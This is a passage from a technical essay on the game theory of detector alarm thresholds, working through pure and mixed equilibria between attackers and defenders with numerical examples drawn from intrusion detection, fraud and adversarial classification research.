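Economists have a standard theorem on pure equilibria, named after Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, a game has a pure equilibrium if

1. each player's set of strategies is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of Euclidean space,
2. each payoff is continuous in all players' strategies,
3. each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy.

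A strategy set is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, and convex if everything between two available strategies is also available. For a single number such as a threshold, a quasi-concave payoff can't fall and then rise again as the number increases. The best responses then form an unbroken interval, which moves without jumping as the opponent's strategy changes. By a fixed-point theorem, there must be a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

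A closed interval of thresholds meets the first premise, but a grid of thresholds doesn't, and neither does a choice of where to place sensors, which a later section covers. The attacker's set also fails the premise if staying away is a separate option rather than the lowest intensity, because that leaves a gap between staying away and the weakest attack.

When detection is certain, the second premise fails, because the attacker's payoff drops from $r(s)$ to $-P$ as soon as the intensity passes the threshold. The attacker's half of the third premise still holds, because the payoff rises until the intensity reaches the threshold, then drops and stays flat. The defender's half usually fails. In the three-level game, for example, the defender facing intensity 2 loses 7 at threshold 1, 10 at threshold 2 and 8 at threshold 3. Thresholds 1 and 3 are both better than threshold 2 because the defender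 should either catch the attack or give up on catching it and avoid the false alarms.

Two premises fail, and the failure of continuity alone can rule out a pure equilibrium. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) reviews theorems that do not require continuity, but they need another condition in its place, as an example by the mathematician Maurice Sion shows. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. The first player gets 1 from the second by choosing 0 when the second player's number is at most 1/2, or by choosing 1 when it is above 1/2, and gets nothing otherwise. Payoffs are quasi-concave, but there is no pure equilibrium, because the first player has a winning reply to any number the second picks, and the second can avoid losing to any number the first picks.

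One substitute for continuity is Reny's condition of better-reply security. It requires that whenever a pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, for any payoffs the players can have arbitrarily close to that pair, at least one player has a strategy that earns more, even if the opponent's choice shifts slightly. The threshold game meets this condition when costs and rewards are continuous. If the attack's intensity is clearly above or below the threshold, the attacker can move to just below the threshold. If the two are equal or nearly equal and the attack gets through, the defender can lower the threshold to just below the attack's intensity. If the attack is caught instead, the attacker can lower the intensity to just below the threshold. All these moves still earn more after a small shift by the opponent. At the lowest threshold, the defender cannot go lower but can switch to a threshold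 with a lower cost.

So it is the defender's two separate good options, not the sudden drop in the attacker's payoff, that prevent a pure equilibrium. Price competition between two shops, one of Reny's examples of a game with jumps, also has a sudden drop, since a shop that charges slightly more than its rival loses all its customers. Yet it has a pure equilibrium in which both shops charge exactly what the product costs them. Undercutting stops there because a lower price loses money and a higher one attracts nobody. The defender also undercuts the attacker, but each time it lowers the threshold, false alarms increase, and at some point going back to a high threshold is better than continuing.

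### Noisy scores

Real detectors can miss an attack by chance, which makes the payoffs continuous. Noise can also remove the defender's second good option, as in the Gaussian-score game, another invented example. Scores for harmless cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for an attack of intensity $a$ are normally distributed with mean $a$ and the same standard deviation. $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function, and $\varphi$ is its density. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds $\tau$, so the false-alarm rate is $1-\Phi(\tau)$ and the attack escapes with probability $\Phi(\tau-a)$.

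A missed attack costs the defender 1, whatever its intensity, and $K$ is the weight of false alarms relative to missed attacks. It is the ratio on the right side of the slope rule, $(c_F/c_M)(1-\pi)/\pi$. The defender's cost is

$$K\bigl(1-\Phi(\tau)\bigr)+\Phi(\tau-a).$$

An attacker who escapes gains $a$ and one who doesn't loses $P$, so an attack is worth

$$a\,\Phi(\tau-a)-P\bigl(1-\Phi(\tau-a)\bigr)=(a+P)\,\Phi(\tau-a)-P.$$

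Staying away is worth 0.

To find the defender's best response, set the derivative of the cost with respect to $\tau$ to zero. This gives $\varphi(\tau-a)=K\varphi(\tau)$, which is the slope rule again. The ratio $\varphi(\tau-a)/\varphi(\tau)$ equals $e^{a\tau-a^2/2}$, so

$$\tau=\frac a2+\frac{\ln K}{a}.$$

The ratio increases with $\tau$. The defender's loss falls until $\tau$ reaches a certain threshold and rises after that, so this threshold is the defender's single best choice and the payoff is quasi-concave.

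For the attacker, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $\Phi(\tau-a)-(a+P)\varphi(\tau-a)$. The first term is the gain from a slightly stronger attack that escapes anyway. The second is the loss from being a little easier to detect. They balance when

$$a+P=\frac{\Phi(\tau-a)}{\varphi(\tau-a)}.$$

As $a$ grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is again a single peak, as long as the attacker attacks.

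The two conditions have exactly one common solution whenever $K$ is above 1. Each condition defines a curve, with $a$ on the horizontal axis and $\tau$ on the vertical one. The attacker's curve always has a slope above 1 and the defender's never has a slope above 1/2, so they can cross at most once. They do cross, because the defender's curve is far above the attacker's for very weak attacks and below it for very strong ones.

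Two sets of numbers give round solutions:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of false alarms, $K$ | 4.48 | 2.18 |
| Penalty, $P$ | 2.477 | 2.877 |
| Intensity, $a$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Threshold, $\tau$ | 2 | 1.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Detection rate | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Attacker's payoff | 0.448 | 0.048 |
| Defender's cost | 0.943 | 0.961 |

In case A, the defender's condition gives $\tau=1/2+\ln 4.48=2.00$. In case B, it gives $\tau=0.3+(\ln 2.18)/0.6=1.60$. In both cases $\tau-a=1$, so the right side of the attacker's condition is $0.8413/0.2420=3.477$, which equals $a+P$. The attacker also earns more than zero, so it has no reason to stay away, and both pairs are pure equilibria. A later section shows that they differ in stability. Players who take turns best-responding approach the equilibrium in case A but move away from the one in case B.

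The defender doesn't do well in either case. The detector catches about one attack in six, and switching it off would raise the defender's loss by only a few per cent, to 1.

A pure equilibrium can still fail to exist here if the attacker prefers to stay away. If the penalty in case B rises from 2.877 to 10, the two curves cross at an intensity of about 0.41 and a threshold of about 2.12. An attack there is worth about −0.04, so the attacker stays away. Without attacks, the defender has nothing to gain from alarms and raises the threshold as far as possible, which makes attacking profitable again. This happens because the attacker's set of options has a gap between staying away and attacking at intensity zero. Even an attack of intensity zero sometimes triggers an alarm by chance, and the attacker then incurs the penalty.

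Noise restores a pure equilibrium only if it spreads attack scores enough that the defender can't catch nearly all attacks by lowering the threshold a little. Suppose that attack scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while harmless scores keep a standard deviation of 1 and the other numbers are those of case A. Against an attack of intensity 1, the defender's loss is 0.95 at a threshold of 0.85, 1.49 at 1.2 and 1.01 at 3, so the defender again has two separate good options. The attacker's best response is to stay slightly more than 0.2 below the threshold, where about 98% or 99% of attacks escape. If the defender then moves the threshold to 0.2 below the attack, the loss from missed attacks falls by about 0.96 and the loss from false alarms rises by at most about 0.74, whatever the attack's intensity. The defender therefore always moves, and there is no pure equilibrium even though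 payoffs are continuous.

### Smoothing the costs of a classifier

Dritsoula and colleagues mention a related result from machine learning for classifiers that combine many features. A game can have a unique pure equilibrium if the classifier must have a particular form, such as logistic regression, where the defender chooses only the weight of each feature. In these prediction games, a learner picks the weights and a data generator, such as a spammer, alters the messages. Each side has a loss that depends on how the classifier scores the messages, plus a penalty. The learner's penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the data generator's grows with the distance between the altered messages and the originals.

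A pure equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and both sets of strategies are compact and convex. This is an application of the general theorem. The known conditions for a *unique* equilibrium are stricter:

- The two losses must have the same curvature at every score. The logistic loss and its mirror image satisfy this.
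- The penalties must be heavy enough. The product of their weights has to exceed a bound that depends on the losses and on how much each message matters to the two sides.
- Unless both sides attach the same importance to each message, the cost of altering one message must not depend on how the data generator alters the others.

The second condition can be interpreted as requiring the learner to penalize large weights heavily when the data generator can easily change messages. This penalty keeps the classifier from reacting strongly to any one feature.

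These conditions exclude the loss that an operator with an alarm threshold has in mind, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and is neither convex nor smooth. The pure equilibrium exists in a game that replaces this error count with a smoothed loss, so it is weak evidence on whether a fixed threshold is stable when the costs come from actual false alarms and missed attacks. By contrast, *Randomization Matters How to Defend Against Strong Adversarial Attacks* treats attacks on a classifier as a zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies, and shows that no equilibrium exists when the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic.

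### More observations per decision

In the game of Yasodharan and Loiseau, a defender who sees many observations before deciding can tell attacks from harmless use more reliably. This has the opposite effect to sharper scores in the Gaussian-score game. Payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact, so a theorem of Glicksberg (1952) guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A pure equilibrium may not exist, because the attacker's payoff need not be quasi-concave. The attacker can either use $q^*$, the distribution it would prefer if detection didn't matter, and expect to be detected, or accept a less preferred distribution as a disguise in the hope of escaping.

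Yasodharan and Loiseau examined this in their example with observations of 0 or 1, where harmless users produce a 1 with probability 0.5 and the attacker can choose any probability from 0.7 to 0.9. They tried two penalties for moving away from 0.8, the distance and the square of the distance, and plotted each side's best responses for different numbers of observations $n$. A pure equilibrium is a point where the two curves cross. The first four columns below give their findings. The last two come from the binomial distribution and show what determines whether a pure equilibrium exists.

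| Cost of disguise | $n$ | Best threshold against 0.8 | Curves cross? | Chance that an attack at 0.7 escapes | Cost of moving to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 200 | 133 ones | no | 12.4% | 10% |
| distance | 250 | 166 ones | yes | 9.6% | 10% |
| squared distance | 700 | 463 ones | no | 1.2% | 1% |
| squared distance | 800 | 529 ones | yes | 0.8% | 1% |

The defender raises an alarm when the number of ones reaches the threshold. An undisguised attack, at 0.8, has almost no chance of escaping. A disguised attack, at 0.7, has a larger chance, but it shrinks as $n$ grows. Once that chance falls below the cost of the disguise, the attacker stops disguising the attack, and the defender's threshold is the right one against an undisguised attack.

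With the squared distance, Yasodharan and Loiseau were surprised that the attacker's best choice seemed to be exactly 0.8, since a very small disguise then adds almost no cost. The best choice must in fact be very slightly below 0.8, because the cost curve is flat at 0.8 while the chance of escape still rises slightly as the attacker moves down. The difference is far too small to appear on their grid or to change the defender's threshold, which is a whole number, so the pure equilibrium still holds.

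Yasodharan and Loiseau say that their numerical results suggest these equilibria, and that they could not prove the one at $n=250$. They do prove that the attacker's equilibrium strategy concentrates around $q^*$ as $n$ grows, under the same condition on the attacker's options that fixes the error rate. This makes a pure equilibrium plausible for large $n$ but doesn't establish one. Their plots show pure equilibria appearing as $n$ increases, but a pure equilibrium can also disappear when $n$ grows. With the distance as cost and equal weights on the two kinds of error, which reproduces their thresholds, the same binomial calculation gives no pure equilibrium at $n=230$, one at 231 and none at 232. The best threshold is 153 ones at both 230 and 231, and the extra observation at 231 makes it harder for the attacker to stay below that threshold, so the disguise stops being worthwhile. At 232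 the threshold rises to 154 and the disguise is worthwhile again.

### A limit on false alarms

Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that a pure equilibrium always exists for a defender who keeps the false-alarm rate under a fixed limit and otherwise cares only about missed attacks, if observations are 0 or 1 and every available attack produces ones more often than harmless users do. The defender's best rule is then the same against all attacks. It counts the ones and uses the lowest threshold the limit allows. At one borderline count, it raises an alarm with a probability chosen to make the false-alarm rate equal the limit exactly. The attacker picks the best reply to this known rule, and the defender has no reason to change it.

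The same reasoning applies when detection is certain and in the Gaussian-score game. If false alarms do the defender no harm up to a limit, the lowest permitted threshold catches everything a higher one would, and its extra false alarms do no harm, so the exception for the lowest threshold applies again. An operator whose staff can investigate a hundred alarms a day, and would otherwise be idle, is roughly in this position. A fixed threshold that produces a hundred alarms a day is then part of an equilibrium, with an attacker who stays at the threshold or, if scores are noisy, near it. This result depends on the staff having nothing else to do. If they have other work, each false alarm takes time from it, and the defender again has to weigh catching the attack against avoiding false alarms.

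## Randomised thresholds and mixed equilibria

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if it has no pure equilibrium. The premises of the general theorem on pure equilibria hold once the players choose probabilities instead of single levels. Their strategy sets are then compact, and also convex because any average of two probability distributions is another one. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so it is continuous and quasi-concave. The attacker's payoff still drops suddenly at the threshold, but moving a little probability from one intensity to another changes the expected payoff only a little.

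### Solving the three-level game

A player is willing to randomise between two options only if both do equally well. To solve the three-level game, we therefore choose each player's probabilities so that the other player is indifferent.

Let the defender choose thresholds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. An attack of intensity 1 always gets through and earns the attacker 1. Threshold 1 catches an attack of intensity 2, and thresholds 1 and 2 both catch an attack of intensity 3, so these attacks earn on average

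$$2-4x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3-5(x_1+x_2).$$

Both equal 1 if $x_1=1/4$ and $x_1+x_2=2/5$. The defender's mix is therefore 1/4, 3/20 and 3/5.

Let the attacker choose intensities 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The defender's expected costs at the three thresholds are

$$7+4y_1,\qquad 2+4y_1+8y_2,\qquad 4y_1+8y_2+12y_3.$$

The first two are equal if $y_2=5/8$, and the last two if $y_3=1/6$, which leaves $y_1=5/24$. The defender's cost is then $7+4\cdot 5/24$, or about 7.83. This is the game's only equilibrium, because if the attacker never used one of the intensities, the defender would drop one of the thresholds, and no pair of strategies would then be best responses to each other.

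Once the attacker has adapted to a fixed threshold, the defender's loss is 11, 10 or 12, depending on the threshold. The best fixed threshold is 2, with a loss of 10. The mix reduces this loss by 22%. The reduction comes from the attacks, whose average damage falls from 8 to 5.78 because a strong attack now carries a risk and the attacker sometimes settles for a weak one. The average loss from false alarms rises slightly, from 2 at threshold 2 to 2.05 under the mix.

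### Why each mix depends on the other side's payoffs

The equations for the defender's probabilities do not include the false-alarm costs. If false alarms at threshold 1 cost 8 instead of 7, the defender's mix stays the same and the attacker's mix changes. Intensity 2 becomes more frequent (3/4 instead of 5/8), intensity 1 becomes rarer (1/12 instead of 5/24), and the defender's cost rises to 8.33. The extra attacks of intensity 2 give the defender just enough reason to keep using threshold 1 despite its higher false-alarm cost.

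As long as both sides still use all three levels, a change in the attacker's payoffs affects only the defender's mix. If the penalty for a detected attack doubles from 2 to 4, the defender needs less detection to keep the attacker indifferent, and uses threshold 3 about 71% of the time instead of 60%. The attacker's mix stays the same. The defender saves on false alarms but more attacks get through, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the harsher penalty leaves the defender's cost at 7.83.

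An indifferent player has no reason of its own to choose these exact probabilities, but the equilibrium requires them because other probabilities would lead the opponent to change strategy. If the defender used threshold 3 slightly more often, the attacker would switch entirely to intensity 3, and the defender would then want to switch to threshold 2.

### When the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game

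The three-level game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum game, but a general condition shows which threshold games are. In the game of Lisý and colleagues, let $d(t)$ be the total damage from missed attacks of intensity $t$. The defender's cost and the attacker's payoff are

$$K(s,t)=B(s)+d(t)\,\mathbf 1[t\le s],$$

$$u_A(s,t)=-P+\bigl(r(t)+P\bigr)\,\mathbf 1[t\le s].$$

If $d(t)=\lambda\,(r(t)+P)$ for some positive number $\lambda$, the first line becomes

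$$K(s,t)=\lambda\,u_A(s,t)+\lambda P+B(s).$$

The attacker can't influence the last two terms, so the intensity that maximises $u_A$ also maximises the defender's cost. Both players therefore have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game where the attacker's payoff equals the defender's cost.

The condition is also necessary for this kind of rearrangement. Detecting an attack of intensity $t$ lowers the attacker's payoff by $r(t)+P$ and raises the defender's by $d(t)$. Best responses don't change if we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number or add an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. But if the ratio between $d(t)$ and $r(t)+P$ varies with intensity, neither step can make it constant. The ratio may differ only at an intensity that no threshold catches, such as intensity 1 in the three-level game.

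In the three-level game, $r(t)+P$ is 3, 4 and 5, and the damages are 4, 8 and 12. If we change only the damages, to 6, 8 and 10, they are exactly twice $r(t)+P$. The attacker's payoffs stay the same, so the defender's mix is still 1/4, 3/20 and 3/5. The attacker's mix becomes 7/40, 5/8 and 1/5. With these damages, the defender's mix costs 8.05 whatever the attacker does, because false alarms cost 2.05 on average and each intensity adds an expected damage of 6 (a certain 6, 8 with probability 3/4, or 10 with probability 3/5).

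The original game has no such guarantee. The defender's loss from the same mix is 6.05, 8.05 or 9.25, depending on the intensity, and 7.83 is the average of these losses over the attacker's equilibrium mix.

For the login case, Lisý and colleagues suggest making the damage proportional to the number of passwords tried, and hence to the attacker's reward alone. That satisfies the condition only if the attacker loses nothing but the reward when an address is blocked. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, detection transfers the same amount $c_d$ from the attacker to the defender for every attack, so the condition always holds. The condition makes the game easier to solve, because solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) gives an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in polynomial time. It also ensures that the defender gets the same payoff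 at every equilibrium, although the attacker's payoff can differ.

Finding all equilibria can be slow in games that aren't equivalent to zero-sum ones. Lisý and colleagues needed up to a minute with 12 thresholds and up to an hour with 14. Finding a single equilibrium took less than a minute even with 100 thresholds, and the complete searches never found more than one.

### Why thresholds are enough

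Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender choose any classifier. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any equilibrium there is another, with the same attacker strategy and the same payoffs, in which the defender mixes only over thresholds on the attacker's reward. If $V$ is the set of possible attacks, the defender therefore needs to consider at most $|V|+1$ thresholds instead of up to $2^{|V|}$ classifiers.

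The proof has three steps. First, the payoffs depend on the defender's mix only through the probability $\delta(v)$ that it detects each attack $v$. An attacker who chooses $v$ has an expected payoff of $R(v)-c_d\,\delta(v)$. The expected false-alarm rate is the sum of $h(v)\,\delta(v)$ over all $v$, where $h(v)$ is the share of harmless users whose behaviour looks like $v$. Two mixes with the same detection probabilities therefore give the same payoffs, even if they use different classifiers.

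Second, at equilibrium the probability of detecting an attack never falls as its reward rises. If the attacker uses two attacks, both must have the same expected payoff, so the more rewarding one must be more likely to be detected. If the attacker never uses an attack that resembles the behaviour of harmless users, any alarm on it would be false, so the defender never raises one.

Third, a mix of thresholds can produce any detection probabilities that rise with the reward. Suppose the defender must detect three attacks, from least to most rewarding, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With probability 0.1 it uses a threshold that catches all three, with probability 0.2 one that catches the two most rewarding, and with probability 0.3 one that catches only the most rewarding. With the remaining probability of 0.4 it raises no alarm. The most rewarding attack is then detected with probability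 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The score in this theorem is the attacker's reward. A standard method such as logistic regression fixes in advance the shape of the boundary between alarm and no alarm. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that such a method is suboptimal if the reward doesn't follow that shape, however well the defender trains it.

The second step depends on how the loss from detection varies. It still works if a detected attacker loses the reward and a fixed penalty, as in the game of Lisý and colleagues, because a more rewarding attack then needs a higher detection probability. It can fail if the penalty grows faster than the reward. Suppose two tax frauds are worth 1 and 2, detection costs the fraudster 2 and 8 respectively, and honesty pays 0. A detection probability of 1/2 removes the profit from the small fraud, but 1/4 is enough for the large one. A defender who sets a threshold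 on the reward can't check the small fraud more often than the large one. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest ranking attacks by reward and penalty together in such cases, but they leave this to future work.

### Why the attacker partly imitates ordinary users

The defender's indifference determines the attacker's mix. Let $\alpha(v)$ be the probability that an attacker chooses $v$. Raising an alarm on $v$ gains the defender $\pi\,c_d\,\alpha(v)$ from attackers and loses $(1-\pi)\,c_F\,h(v)$ on harmless users. Wherever the defender sometimes raises an alarm and sometimes doesn't, the two amounts must be equal, so

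$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_d}\,h(v).$$

In this range, the attacker uses each action in proportion to how often harmless users do. If an attack were more common than the formula allows, the defender would always raise an alarm on it. If it were rarer, the defender would never raise one, and the attacker would use it more.

The attacker imitates harmless users only partially because it has no reason to copy unprofitable behaviour. In a numerical example from Dritsoula and colleagues, each user can hit a server up to 100 times, and harmless users hit it 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution. An attacker earns 1 per hit and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and one user in five is an attacker. The formula then makes $\alpha(v)$ about 4.67 times $h(v)$. Across the whole harmless distribution, these probabilities would add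 up to far more than 1, so they cover only its upper end. 88% of attackers hit the server 24 times or more, with each number of hits as likely relative to the others as it is among harmless users, and the remaining 12% hit it exactly 23 times.

The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 hits with probability 1/120, and raises no alarm the other 36% of the time. An attacker who hits the server 100 times is detected with probability 77/120 and has an expected payoff of 100 − 77 = 23, the same as from 23 hits, which never trigger the alarm. About 97% of attackers stay at 30 hits or below, yet most of the thresholds are far higher, which Dritsoula and colleagues call somewhat counter-intuitive. The high thresholds are needed because the detection probability has to keep rising up to 100 hits, or the largest attacks would become attractive.

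### Thresholds on a continuous scale

Nash's theorem covers finite games, but a threshold can usually be any number in an interval. The approximation result of Lisý and colleagues also covers mixed strategies, so an equilibrium on the grid is a $2\Delta$-equilibrium of the continuous game, meaning that neither player can gain more than $2\Delta$ by switching.

A program can build such a grid by going through the thresholds in order and adding a grid point whenever one of the costs has changed by $\Delta$. It can also leave out any threshold whose background cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold, since a rational defender would never use it.

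A finite grid can't always give the exact optimum. Lisý and colleagues prove this with the example whose background cost is $1-s$ up to 1/2 and $s$ after that, and where adaptive attacks that get through cost the defender 2. The attacker now earns $1+t$ from an undetected attack of intensity $t$ above zero, loses 1 if detected, and can stay away for 0. The defender announces its mix and wants to deter every attack, because even the lowest threshold has a background cost of only 1. If $D(t)$ is the probability that the threshold is below $t$, an attack doesn't pay if

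$$(1-D(t))(1+t)-D(t)\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad D(t)\ge\frac{t+1}{t+2}.$$

The right side rises steadily from 1/2 at intensity 0 to 3/5 at intensity 1/2. To detect no more than necessary, the defender sets the threshold at 0 with probability 50% and at 1/2 with probability 40%, and spreads the remaining 10% continuously in between. With finitely many thresholds, $D(t)$ rises in steps and is higher than necessary between steps, so adding another threshold would always lower the cost.

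However, mixing more than two thresholds reduces the loss only slightly further. The best fixed threshold, 0, gives a loss of 1. A mix of 0 and 1/2 lowers the loss to 0.80, adding a threshold at 1/4 lowers it to 0.789, and the continuous mix lowers it to 0.777. Two thresholds therefore achieve about 90% of the possible reduction.

Another way to randomise over a continuum is to restrict the form of the distributions. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), the learner and the attacker each choose the parameters of a distribution. The learner then draws the classifier's weights from its distribution, and the attacker draws the altered messages from its own. A choice of parameters is again a pure strategy, and an average of two permitted distributions need not be permitted. An equilibrium is therefore not guaranteed, and Rota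 Bulò and colleagues use the theorem of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg to give conditions under which one exists. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, their method gave a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier classifiers designed to resist attacks.

### Why smoothing the ROC curve fails

Classical statistics also uses randomised thresholds. An ROC curve can have a dent, where the point for a threshold $b$ lies below the straight line between the points for two neighbouring thresholds, $a$ and $c$. The standard remedy is to replace $b$ with a random choice between $a$ and $c$, in proportions that keep the false-alarm rate the same. This raises the average detection rate to the straight line, so people who work with ROC curves often assume they have no dents.

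Lisý and colleagues argue that this is wrong when attackers are rational, and say they know of no earlier work that makes the point. A threshold of $b$ leads the attacker to attack at $b$, whereas a mix of $a$ and $c$ leads to an attack at one of those two levels, which may do much more damage.

In the three-level game, threshold 2 lies in a dent against attacks of intensity 2, because it detects none of them and still costs 2 in false alarms. Choosing threshold 1 with probability 2/7 and threshold 3 with probability 5/7 has the same false-alarm cost but detects 2/7 of the attacks. If the attacker stays at intensity 2, the defender's total cost falls from 10 to 7.71. But intensity 3 now gives the attacker a payoff of 1.57, more than either other intensity, and once the attacker switches, the defender's cost rises to 10.57, which is worse than under the fixed threshold. Randomising therefore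 helps only with suitable probabilities.

### Switching thresholds against false sensor readings

In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) study random alarm thresholds for an industrial plant that sends sensor readings to its controller over a network. A detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the threshold. The attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector, and can replace the readings, which gives it complete control over the detector's input. If the attacker also knows the threshold, it can always do the most harm possible without setting off an alarm.

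The defender therefore draws a new threshold from a fixed set at the start of each period. Other defences of this type switch between sensors or add random signals to the plant's inputs, which can worsen the plant's performance. Changing the threshold does not directly affect performance.

Umsonst and colleagues describe each threshold by its mean time between false alarms, $\tau$. The defender loses $c_F/\tau$ to false alarms and $I$ to an undetected attack, and the attacker gains $I$. A detected attack changes neither side's payoff. This is the game of Lisý and colleagues without a penalty, and it meets the condition for equivalence to a zero-sum game because damage and reward are equal. Umsonst and colleagues therefore find the defender's mix of thresholds with a linear program, even when the defender can only assign probabilities to the attacker's possible goals.

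They also prove exactly when an equilibrium with a random threshold exists. With $m$ thresholds in ascending order and a single known type of attacker, the condition is

$$\frac{c_F}{\tau_{m-1}}\le\frac{c_F}{\tau_m}+I_m.$$

If this condition fails, moving from the second-highest threshold to the highest reduces the loss from false alarms by more than the damage from the worst attack the highest threshold lets through. The defender then always uses the highest threshold, which agrees with the earlier condition for a pure equilibrium.

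If the condition holds and $i$ is the lowest threshold in use, the defender chooses threshold $i$ with probability $1-I_i/I_{i+1}$, each threshold $j$ between $i$ and $m$ with probability $I_i/I_j-I_i/I_{j+1}$, and the highest threshold, $m$, with probability $I_i/I_m$. These formulas contain only the attacker's payoffs, so the defender's false-alarm costs affect the probabilities only through the choice of $i$.

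Umsonst and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of four connected water tanks, with six thresholds whose mean times between false alarms ranged from 10 to a million time steps. The lowest threshold produced so many false alarms that the defender never used it. The attacker's payoff was proportional to the threshold, so its payoffs at the other five were in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 : 5 : 6. The defender chose these five with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/10, 1/15 and 1/3, which matches the formulas.

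The attacker chose one of the two weakest of these five attacks 96% of the time, although the highest threshold was in use a third of the time.

Two assumptions favour the defender. The first is that a detected attack gains the attacker nothing. Umsonst and colleagues themselves call this a strong assumption, and justify it by how quickly operators of critical infrastructure have to respond. The second is that the attack finishes before the defender next switches thresholds. They consider this realistic because switching is costly and therefore infrequent, and suggest that a factory could draw a new threshold for each batch of its product.

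Random thresholds also appear in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025), where detection is noisy. An attacker smuggles data out of a company's network by one of two routes, over a longer or shorter time, and the defender sets an alarm threshold on each of four links. With six possible thresholds per link, the defender has 1,296 pure strategies. Both sides randomise at the equilibrium Caulfield computes, and the attacker gets away with about 1.1 of 20 units of data. When the two routes are identical, the defender uses each of two mirror-image settings half the time. In Caulfield's formula, each undetected round adds the same amount to the defender's loss, however little data leaves in it. Slow theft therefore does the defender more harm per unit stolen, and the game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum one.

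### Can operators randomise, and will they?

Game theorists have long asked whether real players use mixed strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues reply that both sides of a detection game have a reason to be unpredictable, and that studies of professional sport have found players randomising in roughly the equilibrium proportions. The athletes presumably learn these proportions by seeing how often their opponents make each choice, rather than by calculating them. An operator can randomise more easily than an athlete, because a computer can choose the threshold at random.

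Their second reply is that the defender should use the equilibrium mix even against an irrational attacker, because it minimises the highest cost the attacker can inflict. This is true in their model, but not in every threshold game. In the original three-level game, the equilibrium mix costs the defender 9.25 if the attacker always chooses intensity 3. The attacker loses nothing by doing so, and intensity 3 can become the attacker's best response if the defender has slightly misestimated the attacker's payoffs. For example, if an undetected attack of intensity 3 is worth 3.5 to the attacker rather than 3, the attacker earns 1.3 from it against this mix and still earns only 1 from the other intensities. If the defender instead chooses thresholds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, the cost is 7.83 whatever the attacker does. This equals the equilibrium cost, and the defender can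 find this mix without knowing the attacker's payoffs.

Keeping the draw secret is a more practical difficulty. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that randomising helps only because the attacker responds to the probabilities rather than the current draw. If the attacker in the three-level game could see each day's threshold, the defender's average loss under the equilibrium mix would be 11.45, which is higher than under the best fixed threshold. Someone guessing passwords from many addresses can learn the day's threshold by speeding up on one address until the operator blocks it. A separate draw for each address would prevent this.

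Choosing at random between known thresholds may stay effective for longer than keeping a single threshold secret. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared the two approaches for classifiers that people try to game, such as those that decide on loans. They drew one of two decision trees at random for each decision. On three data sets, the best pair they found was up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The advantage appeared only where gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and using more than two trees added little. A secret single tree did at least as well as the random pair at first. On credit card fraud data, however, it lost its advantage within 100 decisions once people shared their results, while the random pair kept its advantage even though everyone knew both trees.

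A drawback of separate draws is that two people who behave identically can get different treatment. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, note that the law may forbid this, for example in decisions about applicants. Geary and Gouk answer that a fixed classifier strict enough to deter gaming also turns away qualified people, often those least able to game it. The objection matters less for an alarm that only leads an analyst to look at a log than for one that blocks a user automatically. Where it applies, Braverman and Garg suggest giving the classifier noisier information instead. They construct an example in which a fixed threshold on a noisy signal is more accurate than any fixed threshold on the exact one, because the noise makes manipulation less worthwhile. An institution can commit to this more easily, since restricting the data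 it receives is simpler than ignoring data it already has.

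## Announced thresholds and the value of commitment

Many analyses of alarm thresholds let the defender move first because, as Lisý and colleagues explain, an attacker can run a copy of the detector, but the defender can't study an attack that hasn't happened yet. Moving first lets the attacker adapt to the defender's choice, but it also lets the defender influence which attack follows. Whether this benefits the defender overall depends on what the attacker sees.

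### Seeing the threshold or only the probabilities

An attacker with a copy of the software can see how the detector computes its scores. If the program draws its threshold at random, the attacker can also see how likely each threshold is, but has to probe the live system to learn which one was drawn today.

In the three-level game, the best fixed threshold to announce is 2, which gives the defender a loss of 10 once the attacker matches it. Randomising can't reduce this loss if the attacker sees each draw before attacking, because every threshold then gives a loss of at least 10.

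A loss of 10 is worse than the 7.83 that the defender loses at the Nash equilibrium, where neither side sees the other's choice. A defender limited to a fixed threshold would therefore rather keep it secret in this game. The result is different for a defender who announces the probability of each threshold but hides which one is drawn.

### The best mix to announce

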